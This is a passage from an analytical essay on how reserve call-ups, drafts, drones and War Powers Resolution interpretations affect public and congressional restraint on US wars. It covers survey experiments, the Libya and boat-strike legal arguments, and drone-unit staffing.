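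The Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. Kaine promised to explore "every possible additional tool", and the most promising is control over funding. Ending the war by law would probably require overriding a veto, but a single chamber can refuse to pass a spending bill. Existing funding is due to run out on 11 December, and two House Democrats said in November that they would oppose any funding package that did not bar offensive operations in Iran. The Pentagon could still fight for some time with the money and weapons it already has.

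### Why the reserves made little difference

Of the links between force structure and public mobilization, the call-up as a public act failed most clearly. Some reservists were already in the Middle East when the war began, others came from the operation in Venezuela, and those who left home for this war did so without a prominent presidential announcement. Hashem writes approvingly that the military "does not deploy first and then call the Guard and Reserve later". He reasonably wants better benefits for people who serve this way. But if active and reserve units deploy together from the start, the public has no separate moment to consider whether to call up the reserves.

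Citizens and Congress judged the war anyway. *Iran issues warning to Gulf states* (Hafezi and Nakhoul, 2026) links to a late-July poll in which only one in three Americans backed it. Members of Congress argued mainly about the war's legality, its lack of a clear goal, deaths and the price of fuel, which rose because shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had largely stopped. Fuel prices affected nearly every household, many more than the call-up did.

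People also drew different conclusions from the deaths. The House passed its July resolution days after four US troops died, but Representative Brian Mast, who led the opposition, read the names of 18 dead service members as a reason to continue the war.

Public opposition had not ended the war by early December, though it may have helped keep it smaller. In October the United States was reducing its forces in the region during indirect talks with Iran, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*. The talks could explain the reduction as easily as the coming election could.

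Few reservists served in the war. Even if "thousands" meant 10,000, that would be little more than 1 percent of the Selected Reserve. In the Gulf War, the services called up about 213,000 people. An air war can depend on reservists for an essential job, such as refueling, and still call up too few of them for most of the country to notice.

The war's length matters less than its size. A president who expects to fight for six weeks has no reason to worry about how long reservists may serve. This war went on for more than nine months, but that is still within the time limits of the call-up laws, and the services can replace one group of reservists with another.

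A ground invasion, by contrast, would need fuel, transport and medical units that the Army keeps mostly in the reserves. Small Wars Journal warned in May that a lasting ground presence would shift more of the burden onto them. Records of Trump's deliberations may eventually show whether the prospect of a large call-up discouraged him from sending divisions into Iran. If it did, reliance on the reserves helped limit the war, but he could still start and continue it from the air without asking the public to accept a large mobilization.

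## Survey experiments on drafts, reserve call-ups and drones

Each war from Vietnam to Iran was fought with one mix of troops, and many other things could have affected public opinion at the time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the call-ups. Political scientists have tried to do so with survey experiments. In the one most relevant to the Abrams Doctrine, Americans were less willing to support military action when they expected a draft, but a reserve call-up did not reduce their support.

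In a survey experiment, researchers write several short descriptions of a war that are identical except for one detail, such as whether the soldiers are volunteers or draftees. They give each respondent one version at random and ask how strongly they support the war. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in age, party and general attitude to war. If 55 percent of those who read about volunteers support the war and 45 percent of those who read about draftees do, then mentioning a draft lowered support by ten percentage points, provided the gap is too large to be chance.

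### Drafts and personal risk

Scholars used to disagree about whether a draft would lower support for a war, by making its burdens more obvious, or raise it, by showing that the war was important. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) tested this with an experiment on Americans and found strong evidence that a draft lowers support. They got the same result in several settings and attributed it to self-interest.

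The effect also depends on whether people think the draft is fair. Kriner and Shen (2016) ran two experiments for *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, described in Peace Science Digest's *Military Draft, Inequality, and War Support*. In February 2011 respondents read that North Korea was threatening to invade South Korea and that the United States might send a large force to defend it. Some also read that this would require a draft, and some of that group read a statement about whether the draft would make military sacrifice more equal. Reading about a draft significantly lowered support among Democrats, but less so if the draft would spread the sacrifice more evenly. Republicans responded to neither piece of information.

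The second experiment, in July 2014, described a terrorist attack that had killed dozens of service members at a US base abroad, and a proposed war to overthrow the government thought to have sponsored it. This time the draft significantly lowered support in both parties. The promise of more equal sacrifice again brought Democrats' support back up but did not significantly change Republicans' support. A fairer draft therefore seems to discourage war less, which is a problem for anyone who wants a draft both to discourage war and to share its burden fairly.

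Survey respondents are in no danger from an imaginary draft, so real drafts provide better evidence about self-interest. From late 1969 the US government used a lottery to decide which young men to draft for Vietnam. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker compared men with different lottery numbers, and The National Interest's *News Flash* (2011) quotes their findings. Men whose low numbers put them at risk became more antiwar, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with safe numbers, and traces of the difference remained in the 1990s. Military service did not explain the difference, so the risk of being sent seems to have been enough to change their views.

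Members of Congress responded to risks to their own families. McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023), in *No Kin in the Game*, analyzed 248 draft-era roll-call votes. Legislators with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription than those with daughters of the same age. Since chance decides a child's sex, this comparison comes close to a randomized experiment. However, the votes were on conscription, and a legislator could oppose the draft while supporting the war.

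Conscription in peacetime seems to affect attitudes much less. Denmark also chooses its conscripts by lottery, and Jakobsen and Serritzlew (2026), in *Does universal conscription impose a civic penalty?*, surveyed men about 15 years after they took part in the lottery. Those selected were more interested in politics than the others, but did not differ in trust, national attachment or willingness to contribute to society. The contrast with Vietnam suggests that the danger of war, more than compulsory service itself, turned young Americans against the government's policy.

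### Reserve call-ups

In *Citizens to Soldiers*, Blankshain, Cohn and Kriner (2022) made the comparison most relevant to the doctrine. In an experiment, they asked Americans about military action that would rely on the standing volunteer force, a draft, or mobilized reserves. As in earlier studies, respondents who expected a draft were less supportive. Mobilizing the reserves did not lower support, even though it should affect more people than using the standing force alone and suggests a larger war.

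Blankshain and colleagues then tested two reasons why manpower policy might affect support. People might oppose a war because they expect to bear some of the burden themselves, or because they expect the overall burden to be heavy, which the researchers measured by asking about likely casualties. Either expectation can explain a gap in support between the groups only if it differs between them and people who hold it are less supportive.

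Respondents who expected more casualties supported the mission less. But those who expected a personal burden were no less supportive than the rest, so in this experiment personal burden could not explain why the draft reduced support. Together, the two expectations left much of the difference in support between the manpower policies unexplained. Blankshain and colleagues suggest that norms and values account for some of it.

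The finding about casualties is less certain than the main comparison. The researchers randomly assigned the manpower policies, but respondents guessed the casualties themselves, and people who already dislike a war may expect it to go badly.

The finding about personal burden is hard to reconcile with Horowitz and Levendusky's explanation of the draft's effect, or with the evidence from the Vietnam lottery. Perhaps a real lottery number frightens people more than a sentence in a survey does. If so, survey experiments may understate how much self-interest would matter in an actual draft.

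Values could explain why people object to a draft but not to a call-up, since draftees are forced to fight and reservists chose to join. *Why They Fight*, based on a nationally representative survey of Americans, reports that people who think of soldiers as patriots or good citizens are more supportive of a proposed mission. Respondents may see reservists the same way and feel that those who are called up are only doing what they agreed to do.

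Alternatively, a call-up may have two effects that cancel out. It makes a war look costlier, but may also make it look more important, as some scholars had expected a draft to do. Familiarity could also matter. By 2022 Americans had seen two decades of continuous call-ups and had gone nearly fifty years without a draft, so a draft would have seemed a much bigger change.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that calling up reservists reduces public support for a war. It is weaker evidence against the doctrine's broader claim that a call-up gets people to think about a war, because everyone in a survey experiment has just read about the war and has to give an opinion on it.

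### Drones and ground troops

Critics of drones have long argued that weapons that keep soldiers out of danger make democracies more willing to go to war. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) tested whether drones make the public more willing to approve an attack.

In one experiment, Walsh and Schulzke asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, recruited by the polling firm YouGov, to imagine that they were the secretary of defense. Each respondent saw five pairs of planned attacks and chose one from each pair. The plans varied at random in six features, including the weapon, the purpose and the risk to civilians. With 10,000 plans to analyze, the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices and compare the effects. The table leaves out the sixth feature, international opinion, which had mixed effects.

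| Change in the plan | Effect on how often people chose it |
|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft instead of a drone | Slightly lower, within the range of chance |
| Ground troops instead of a drone | Lower |
| Stopping a foreign state from disrupting oil shipments, instead of denying al Qaeda a safe haven | Lower, by about as much as using ground troops |
| Stopping genocide, instead of denying al Qaeda a safe haven | Slightly higher, within the range of chance |
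| High instead of low likelihood of civilian casualties | Lower, by more than using ground troops |
| Moderate or high instead of low chance of success | Higher, by more than the difference between drones and ground troops |
| An enemy commander as the target instead of low-level fighters | Higher |

Republicans were more willing than Democrats to approve attacks in general, with average ratings of 4.7 and 3.9 on a seven-point scale, but both groups preferred drones to ground troops.

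In a second experiment, respondents read one of three versions of a mock news story about a planned U.S. attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen, using drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Walsh and Schulzke ran it on another 1,000 people from YouGov and on 1,202 recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. People who read about drones were again more supportive than those who read about paratroopers, but the gap between drones and crewed aircraft was fairly small.

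Respondents expected far fewer American casualties from a drone strike, but they did not think it more likely to succeed or less likely to kill civilians. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that respondents preferred drones because they wanted to avoid military casualties.

The wording of the stories may have contributed to this result. In the drone story, no American personnel would be at risk, and in the aircraft story, the militants were thought to have no weapons that could attack the aircraft. The paratrooper story did not mention risk. But the first experiment, which gave no information about military casualties, produced a similar pattern, so the wording probably does not explain the whole result.

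Removing the pilot from an aircraft therefore seems to change public support very little. Respondents cared more about whether the United States would send troops to fight on the ground. The pilot may have mattered little partly because Americans were used to fighting enemies who could rarely shoot down an aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke worry that people might wrongly expect equally few losses in a war against a stronger state. If machines replaced infantry as well as pilots, the larger difference in support between using drones and sending ground troops would be a better guide to how public support might change.

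Even that gap was modest, and Walsh and Schulzke think it would change the majority view only when the public was closely divided. More than 70 percent of Americans favored the invasion of Iraq in 2003, although it meant a large ground war. In July 2026 only about one in three backed the war with Iran, which the United States was fighting mainly from the air.

People may also judge a war by standards unrelated to its cost to Americans. In *A Matter of Principle*, 3,360 US citizens each evaluated ten imaginary interventions. On average, they supported an intervention more if the local population consented, even when the intervention was supposed to cost nothing. So even if soldiers faced no risk, the public would still have other reasons to oppose a war.

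### What people infer from the weapon

Two years later one of the book's authors cast doubt on its main finding. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, pointed out that leaders choose weapons to suit the conflict, and may send drones where the danger to ground troops is especially high. Someone who reads about a drone strike may therefore picture a different conflict from someone who reads about paratroopers, even if the rest of the text is identical. The gap in support could come from that difference rather than from the weapon itself.

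In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh told respondents that the weather had determined whether the United States would use drones or ground troops. With this explanation, support for the attack no longer differed between the two.

This is a serious problem for the claim that drones in themselves make people readier to use force. It doesn't rule out an effect in real politics, though, because presidents choose drones for strategic reasons and the public can draw its own conclusions from that choice. If those conclusions make an attack more popular, a president gains support by using drones, even if the weapon itself isn't the cause. The earlier experiments may come closer to measuring that political advantage, while the 2020 experiments better isolate the effect of the technology.

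The same objection applies to experiments on drafts and call-ups, since people may assume that a president would need a draft only for a long and bloody war. Blankshain and colleagues could partly address this because they asked respondents how many casualties they expected. But people can also assume many other things, such as who the enemy is. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments*, a study in Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine, found that about 20 percent of respondents thought of specific countries even though the researchers encouraged them not to.

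### Autonomous weapons

Newer experiments deal with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input after launch. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports one in which 999 US citizens read about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents. The commander had to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one, and the participants said which they preferred. Most of the five versions of the story varied the risk that each drone would hit the wrong target or said who would be responsible if civilians died.

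Respondents generally disliked the autonomous drone, but many switched to it when they read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Telling them that a military officer would be responsible for mistakes did not make the autonomous drone more acceptable.

*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three.

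These studies suggest that public dislike of autonomous weapons would do little to prevent their use if they became more accurate than weapons under human control. They provide little evidence on whether such weapons would make people more willing to go to war. In the American experiment, the operation was already under way, and the only choice was between two drones. Neither carried a crew, so the choice between them would not have changed the expected number of American deaths. The difference in expected American deaths was the main reason Walsh and Schulzke's respondents supported using drones more than using paratroopers.

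### From public opinion to war

In data on 177 states from 1816 to 2011, Margulies (2024), in *Drafting restraint*, did not find that countries with conscription started fewer conflicts, as might be expected of them if a draft lowers support for war. Neither conscript nor volunteer forces were associated with greater restraint, and both were more likely to be associated with a higher chance of starting a conflict.

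Margulies suggests that conscription often reaches too few people to worry a government. Denmark conscripts only about 6.5 percent of the men in each age group. Even during the Vietnam War, fewer than 20 percent of the draft-age people who served in the US military were draftees, and more than 57 percent of eligible men legally avoided service. Margulies therefore also looked at the share of the population in uniform, but found that armies were rarely large enough for this share to matter. The Selected Reserve makes up only about 0.2 percent of the US population, so a reserve call-up would reach even fewer households than most drafts.

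His results do not prove that conscription fails to restrain governments. A country with dangerous neighbors is more likely both to draft its citizens and to get into conflicts, which could hide a restraining effect. But the results do show the risk of predicting war directly from a survey, because a government can ignore public opinion or start a conflict too small to involve many of its conscripts.

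Survey experiments also miss effects that take years to develop. *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey 2025) reviews how the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq changed American opinion. Early in each war, public support and deference to the president rose briefly, which made it easier to introduce institutional changes that later proved hard to reverse. The national emergency declared in September 2001 looks like an example, since presidents have kept renewing it long after that support faded.

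Actual deaths can affect opinion in ways that a casualty estimate in a survey does not. *Losing on the Home Front?* uses survey answers from 26,776 people in nine countries that had troops in Afghanistan. Their interview dates were unrelated to when soldiers died, so the study could estimate how deaths changed opinion. Deaths increased news coverage of the war and public demand for withdrawal. The effect was much weaker when major sports matches at about the same time crowded the war out of the news.

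Communities that have suffered disproportionate losses in the past are less willing to support new military ventures, according to research by Kriner and Shen that Walsh and Schulzke cite. The doctrine's supporters expect a similar effect from losses in reserve units, such as those of the Ohio-based Marines in 2005. An experiment that asks isolated individuals about an imaginary war cannot reproduce this effect, or the conversations that follow in a town that has lost several people.

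These surveys also count everyone's opinion equally. A governor who has lost much of the state's National Guard, or an employer who has lost key workers, can pressure members of Congress in ways that measures of average public support do not show.

Presidents act on how they expect the public to react. Johnson thought in 1965 that a call-up would hurt him more politically than enlarging the draft. The 2022 experiment suggests that Americans today would object more to a draft. Johnson may have been right about his own time, when monthly draft calls were routine and a call-up would have been a dramatic change. But a president who believed the same today could fight a smaller war to avoid calling up reservists, even if most of the public would accept a call-up.

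## Libya 2011 and the 2025 boat strikes: war with few Americans at risk

Surveys suggest that Americans more readily support an attack when it endangers few of their own troops. Two administrations have argued that low risk to Americans also matters legally. In 2011 President Barack Obama's lawyers said the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit did not apply to the air campaign in Libya, partly because Americans faced so little risk. In 2025 the Trump administration relied almost entirely on low risk to argue that the limit did not apply to its strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs. If they were right, keeping soldiers out of danger can free a president from a legal check on war as well as a political one.

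### Obama's argument on Libya

In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorized force to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Qaddafi's army, and the United States and its allies began bombing. President Obama reported to Congress within 48 hours and ruled out ground troops, except to rescue personnel. On 4 April the United States handed command to NATO and took a supporting role. Obama continued the campaign after the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on 20 May, although Congress had not voted to authorize it.

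His administration explained why on 15 June. Two weeks later, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave senators a fuller explanation in *Libya and War Powers* (Koh, 2011). He relied on the executive branch's narrow 1975 definition of hostilities and argued that four features of the Libyan operation together kept it outside the 60-day rule.

The mission was limited because US forces were supporting a NATO operation with a narrow purpose. The danger to Americans was limited too, as none had been hurt or involved in sustained fighting. Koh also saw little risk of escalation without ground troops, and contrasted Libya with the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States had more than 400,000 troops in the region.

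The last feature was the modest amount of force. The United States mostly provided intelligence and refueling, while its allies flew the great majority of the strike missions. American aircraft attacked air defenses, and Predator drones hit a limited number of other targets. In Kosovo in 1999, by comparison, the United States supplied two-thirds of the aircraft for a 78-day campaign with more than 14,000 strike sorties. Koh said the administration might have reached a different conclusion about Libya "had any of these elements been absent."

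Koh's argument about danger had some basis in the text. The 60-day rule covers the introduction of US forces "into hostilities", and he read this to mean that Congress was mainly worried about American troops in threatening situations abroad. He also had precedents. In Lebanon in 1983 the Reagan administration denied that marines were in hostilities, although attackers had killed four of them and wounded several dozen. A decade later more than two dozen US soldiers died in Somalia, and the Clinton administration did not apply the 60-day rule there either. Long before they had armed drones, presidents had therefore avoided the limit even while Americans were dying.

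Obama's lawyers disagreed about Libya. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch normally treats as binding, opposed Koh's view, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. Congress was also divided. The Democratic leaders of both chambers thought Obama could continue the campaign. John Boehner, the Republican speaker of the House, said on 1 June that the administration had met the law's requirements, but later warned Obama in a letter that he would violate the law unless he got authorization or withdrew. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text declaring that the operations, including the drone strikes, were hostilities. But Congress passed no law authorizing or ending the campaign, and US forces stayed involved for about seven months.

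### The strikes on boats

On 2 September 2025 US forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people. President Trump reported the strike to Congress two days later, which set the 60-day limit at 3 November. By 2 November the military had carried out 15 strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific and killed 65 people, by Just Security's count.

Just before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a few lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities and that the administration would not ask for approval or more time. He also stressed that nobody was attacking US forces in response, as Lyngaas reports in *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn't need its approval for military strikes*. The Daily Herald's *Trump administration tells Congress war law doesn't apply to cartel strikes* quotes a senior official as saying that, even on the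 broadest reading, the law was about "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". Most of the strikes came from drones launched from ships, too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

The strikes continued after the deadline by which the War Powers Resolution, if it applied, required them to stop. By 20 September 2026, 69 strikes had killed at least 231 people, according to CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026). Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) lists the 30 November strike as the 73rd the military had disclosed. Another on 5 December raised the toll to at least 248, CBS News reports in *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). About three-quarters of these people died after the deadline.

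Opponents in Congress have failed to stop the boat strikes. In October 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution against them, 48 to 51. On 6 November it refused to take up another, on hostilities against Venezuela, according to *Congress Tries to Pull War Powers Back From the White House* (2025). On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro.

Five Republican senators joined the Democrats the following week to advance a resolution against further attacks on Venezuela. Senator James Risch, a Republican, objected that the law allows such resolutions only during "ongoing hostilities" and that US forces were no longer in the country. The Signal's *Senate shelves bill to block military action in Venezuela* (2026) reports that the Senate split 50–50 on his objection and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie in Risch's favor. Two of the five Republicans had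 changed sides under pressure from Trump, according to AP (2026).

That vote ended the resolution's right to a fast vote, so Republican leaders could block it. The meaning of "hostilities" therefore determines whether a president has to stop after 60 days, and it can also determine whether his opponents are able to force a vote on stopping him sooner.

Both routes remain in dispute. House Democrats introduced another resolution against the boat strikes in September 2026. On 1 December, Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, urged Congress in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* to use the annual defense authorization act instead. That approach does not depend on what "hostilities" means, though a president can veto that bill too.

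### What Congress meant by "hostilities"

The House committee that drafted the law in 1973 replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities", which it considered "somewhat broader in scope". Its report counts even a confrontation without shots as hostilities, so it is hard to accept what Koh told senators, that the report gave no clear direction on what either term meant.

This history is a problem for both administrations because each said that the United States was in an armed conflict. Koh said so about Libya, as a matter of international law, in *Questions for the Record* (Koh 2011). The Trump administration told Congress that it was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels, a position that the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (2025) calls "seemingly incongruent" with its denial of hostilities. If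 the committee used the words as its report describes, there can be no armed conflict without hostilities. Government lawyers can answer that the two terms may differ because they come from different bodies of law, but that doesn't explain why "hostilities" should be the narrower term.

Congress also had an air war in mind when it passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973. President Nixon was bombing Cambodia that year over congressional objections, and Representative Clement Zablocki, who helped write the law, said that "the arrogance of the executive branch" about the bombing had helped it pass. Congress is therefore very unlikely to have meant to exclude air strikes. The bombing is weaker evidence about strikes that put no Americans at risk, because the aircraft over Cambodia had crews.

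The executive branch can point to Senator Jacob Javits, another of the law's main sponsors. When a member of a House committee asked him whether "hostilities" was too vague, he agreed that it was and said "that decision would be for the President to make". His answer supports giving presidents some discretion, but it does not show that they may exempt every attack on people who cannot fight back.

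Presidents had treated such attacks as hostilities before. Just Security lists the cruise missiles that President Bill Clinton fired at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama's strikes on radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump's own strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. The presidents reported all of them under the War Powers Resolution, although Americans were in little danger. Trump reported the first boat strike in the same way. These reports help show how government lawyers understood "hostilities" when they were not trying to escape a deadline. But the presidents gave up little by reporting the earlier attacks, because each ended long before the 60-day limit.

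Majorities in later Congresses also read "hostilities" broadly. According to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, Congress counted refueling other countries' aircraft in flight as hostilities in the 2019 resolution on Yemen, and did the same for the drone strike that killed General Qasem Soleimani in a 2020 resolution on Iran. Trump vetoed both resolutions, so neither binds a president.

A former military lawyer might add that the law was meant for small, safe operations. The Cipher Brief's *Trump's Latest Military Campaign Tests the Limits of Presidential War Powers* points out that Vietnam also began with small numbers of troops and "limited risk" air operations. Legislators had learned that Congress can prevent a war much more easily than it can end one, since cutting off money looks like abandoning the troops. Exempting low-risk operations would remove the time limit when it is most useful.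 The raid on Venezuela, four months after the first boat strike, shows how quickly a campaign can grow, though Trump might have ordered it anyway.

### How far each argument reaches

Koh's argument was narrower than the one Trump's officials made in public. The table applies his four tests to Libya, to the boat strikes as they stood at the 60-day deadline, and to a hypothetical campaign in which machines do nearly all the fighting.

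| Koh's test | Libya, from April 2011 | Boat strikes, November 2025 | Large campaign fought by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited mission | Yes, in support of NATO | Doubtful, with no announced end | Probably not |
| Little danger to Americans | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the enemy cannot reach ships and bases |
| Little risk of escalation | Yes, according to Koh | Doubtful, with eight warships in the Caribbean and a carrier on the way | Probably not |
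| Modest force | Yes, few US strikes | Arguably, 15 strikes on small boats | No |

A large campaign fought with machines would clearly pass at most one of Koh's tests, so the 60-day limit should still apply to it. Under the 2025 argument, the limit depends only on whether the people under attack can hit Americans, however many of them are killed. If they can't, a president could send thousands of uncrewed aircraft against their country for a year without the time limit ever starting. Brian Finucane, who used to advise the State Department on the War Powers Resolution, told the Washington Post that the argument covers "any standoff weapon against someone who cannot shoot back".

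The administration has kept its legal opinion on the boat strikes secret, so its full reasoning may contain other limits. It let members of Congress read the opinion in November 2025, and one senator said the opinion "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world", according to ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

Low risk also helps a president argue that an operation does not infringe Congress's constitutional power to declare war. In 2011 the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that an operation is a "war" in the constitutional sense only if it is prolonged and substantial, typically involving "exposure of U.S. military personnel to significant risk". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* reports that the rationale for the boat strikes appears to follow the same logic.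 A force of machines would therefore make it easier to argue that a president may start a campaign without Congress's approval and continue it beyond 60 days.

The low-risk argument depends on the enemy's weapons, so it is most useful against smugglers, militias and weak states. Iran could reach US bases, and during the war with Iran the administration relied on the ceasefire instead of claiming that Americans were safe. Better machines might extend the argument to somewhat stronger enemies, but a country with long-range missiles can still kill people at bases far from the front.

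The need to call up reservists and the War Powers Resolution's time limit are both supposed to restrain presidents. A call-up depends on how many people a war needs, while the time limit, under the 2025 reading, depends on how many Americans are in danger. Uncrewed weapons could reduce both numbers. Congress could restore the legal check by defining hostilities to include attacks that put no American at risk, as several bills would, but changing the definition would not bring back the need for reservists.

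### Do uncrewed weapons make war more likely?

The legal argument matters more if weapons that keep their users safe also make governments readier to fight. *Killer drones* (Sauer and Schörnig, 2012) explains why they might, especially in democracies. It starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will be very cautious about starting one. Many scholars concluded from this that democracies are peaceful. Sauer and Schörnig reply that Kant described people weighing the burdens of war, so anything that lightens those burdens can lead them to choose war.

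Their theory is that voters tolerate heavy losses in a war for national survival but not in a "war of choice", such as a humanitarian intervention. If casualties rise in a war of choice without visible progress, public support can collapse and force the government to stop. Leaders who expect this look for ways to fight without losing soldiers. They can hire contractors or combine air power with local troops, but both have had mixed results.

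Drones also seem cheap and precise, which appeals to voters who dislike military spending and civilian deaths. Leaders then approve missions they would have rejected if soldiers had been at risk. Aversion to casualties once kept democracies out of such wars, but it now leads them to buy weapons that make the wars acceptable.

Sauer and Schörnig found that 24 of the 34 countries listed as owning medium or large drones in 2011 were democracies. That fits the theory but does not establish it, since, as Sauer and Schörnig acknowledge, democracies also tend to be richer. Owning drones also does not show that a country fights more wars. They cite Obama's legal argument on Libya as an example of the lower threshold for using force.

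Libya is an awkward example of drones reducing the risk to Americans, however, because Predators played only a minor part. The campaign was safe for Americans mainly because allied pilots flew most of the strikes and Qaddafi's forces could do little against them. Obama could have made nearly the same legal argument without drones.

A broader objection is that low-risk war is older than drones. Clinton hit Afghanistan and Sudan with missiles in 1998. The next year NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days with crewed aircraft, and Yugoslav forces fired more than 700 missiles at them without killing any allied airmen. If presidents could already attack at so little risk, taking the pilot out of the aircraft should not change their decisions much. Similarly, in the drone experiments, public support was only slightly higher for drone strikes than for strikes by crewed aircraft.

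Sauer and Schörnig's partial answer is that drones can keep pilots safe without making strikes less accurate. NATO's pilots stayed high over Yugoslavia to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which made their bombing less accurate. Cruise missiles use more explosive than many targets require. A drone can circle for hours, fly lower and wait for a better moment to fire. Drones may therefore matter less for saving pilots than for letting a government keep up small attacks for months without losing its own people or causing the large accidents that attract attention.

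The boat strikes match that description, with more than 70 small attacks over 15 months. But smuggling crews could hardly have threatened a jet or a patrol plane either, and the official who defended the strikes said only that drones carried out most of them. Drones probably made the campaign cheaper and easier to sustain, but it is much less clear that Trump would have held back without them.

Ground combat would be a better test of the theory because governments still have no safe substitute for soldiers there. Obama ruled out ground troops in Libya, and Koh cited their absence as a reason to expect few casualties and little escalation. If machines could seize and hold a city, a president might order an invasion with few Americans in danger, and his lawyers could defend it with arguments that have so far covered only attacks from the air and sea.

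## The people behind uncrewed weapons

People still build and repair uncrewed systems, fly or supervise them, study their images and decide what they attack. These jobs matter to the Abrams Doctrine because a law or a force structure can make a war depend on people only where they have work to do. In 2025 and 2026, US and Ukrainian drone units still needed many people, but robots and software were quickly taking over some of the most dangerous jobs, and people could do much of the remaining work far from the fighting.

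### How many people one drone takes

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large armed drone that US Air Force crews fly by satellite link, mostly from bases in the United States. The Air Force counts Reaper flights in patrols, each of which keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock. The table adds up the jobs that The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists for one patrol with four aircraft.

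| Job | Launch and recovery | Mission control | Intelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 55 | 8 | 14 | 77 |
| Video and signals intelligence | 0 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Leadership | 0 | 16 | 23 | 39 |
| Pilots and sensor operators | 8 | 20 | 0 | 28 |
| Weapons tactics | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Mission coordinators | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 63 | 54 | 95 | 212 |

The 212 people amount to 53 for each of the four aircraft. Only 28 of them fly the drone or control its cameras and other sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives an older, lower Air Force figure of about 170 people per patrol.

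In May 2026 the Air Force was flying 56 patrols worldwide with about 135 Reapers, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). At 170 to 212 people per patrol, they would take about 9,500 to 11,900 people, or 70 to 88 per aircraft. The estimate is rough because the staffing figures are at least ten years old.

General Steven Kwast complained in *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018) that a drone takes about 10 people to operate at any given time, compared with about 1.5 for a crewed aircraft. The comparison is a little unfair to drones because crewed aircraft spend much less time in the air. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016) explains that the Air Force assigns ten pilots and ten sensor operators to each drone patrol because they work in shifts every day of the year and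 need time for leave and training.

Ukraine's drones are mostly far smaller and need fewer people each. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. The drone maker RSI Europe describes a team of a pilot, a navigator who leads the team, and an engineer who attaches the explosives. The Unmanned Systems Forces' *Bomber Crew Operations* (2025) shows a crew of three for the Vampire, a heavy drone that drops bombs and delivers supplies.

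Those ratios leave out mechanics, instructors and staff officers. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?* reports that about 80,000 Ukrainian service members take part in drone operations in some way. About 15,000 of them serve in the country's specialized drone branch, which recruits roughly two non-pilots for every pilot.

### Building, repair and transport

Building small drones takes little labor. Soldering an FPV drone by hand takes up to 45 minutes, according to *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025). Ukraine can afford to make four million drones a year, according to *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025). Soldering all of them by hand would occupy about 1,500 people working 2,000 hours a year. Assembly, testing and making the parts would require more workers, but the total would probably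 still be small for a country at war.

Repair takes more people, at least for large drones. A Reaper with a full set of sensors can cost $50 million, so the Air Force has good reason to employ 55 maintenance workers where it lands. But Iran shot down enough Reapers in 2026 that the Air Force now wants a replacement cheap enough to lose, and manufacturers must be able to increase production within months. A force that replaces its drones instead of repairing them would need fewer mechanics at air bases and more factory workers.

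Transport is changing fastest. In Ukraine, trucks bring supplies to points behind the front, and smaller vehicles take them closer. Soldiers used to carry them the rest of the way on foot, but ground robots now do much of this carrying and also bring back wounded soldiers. *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) counts 7,511 such missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. By October the monthly total had passed 30,000, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026).

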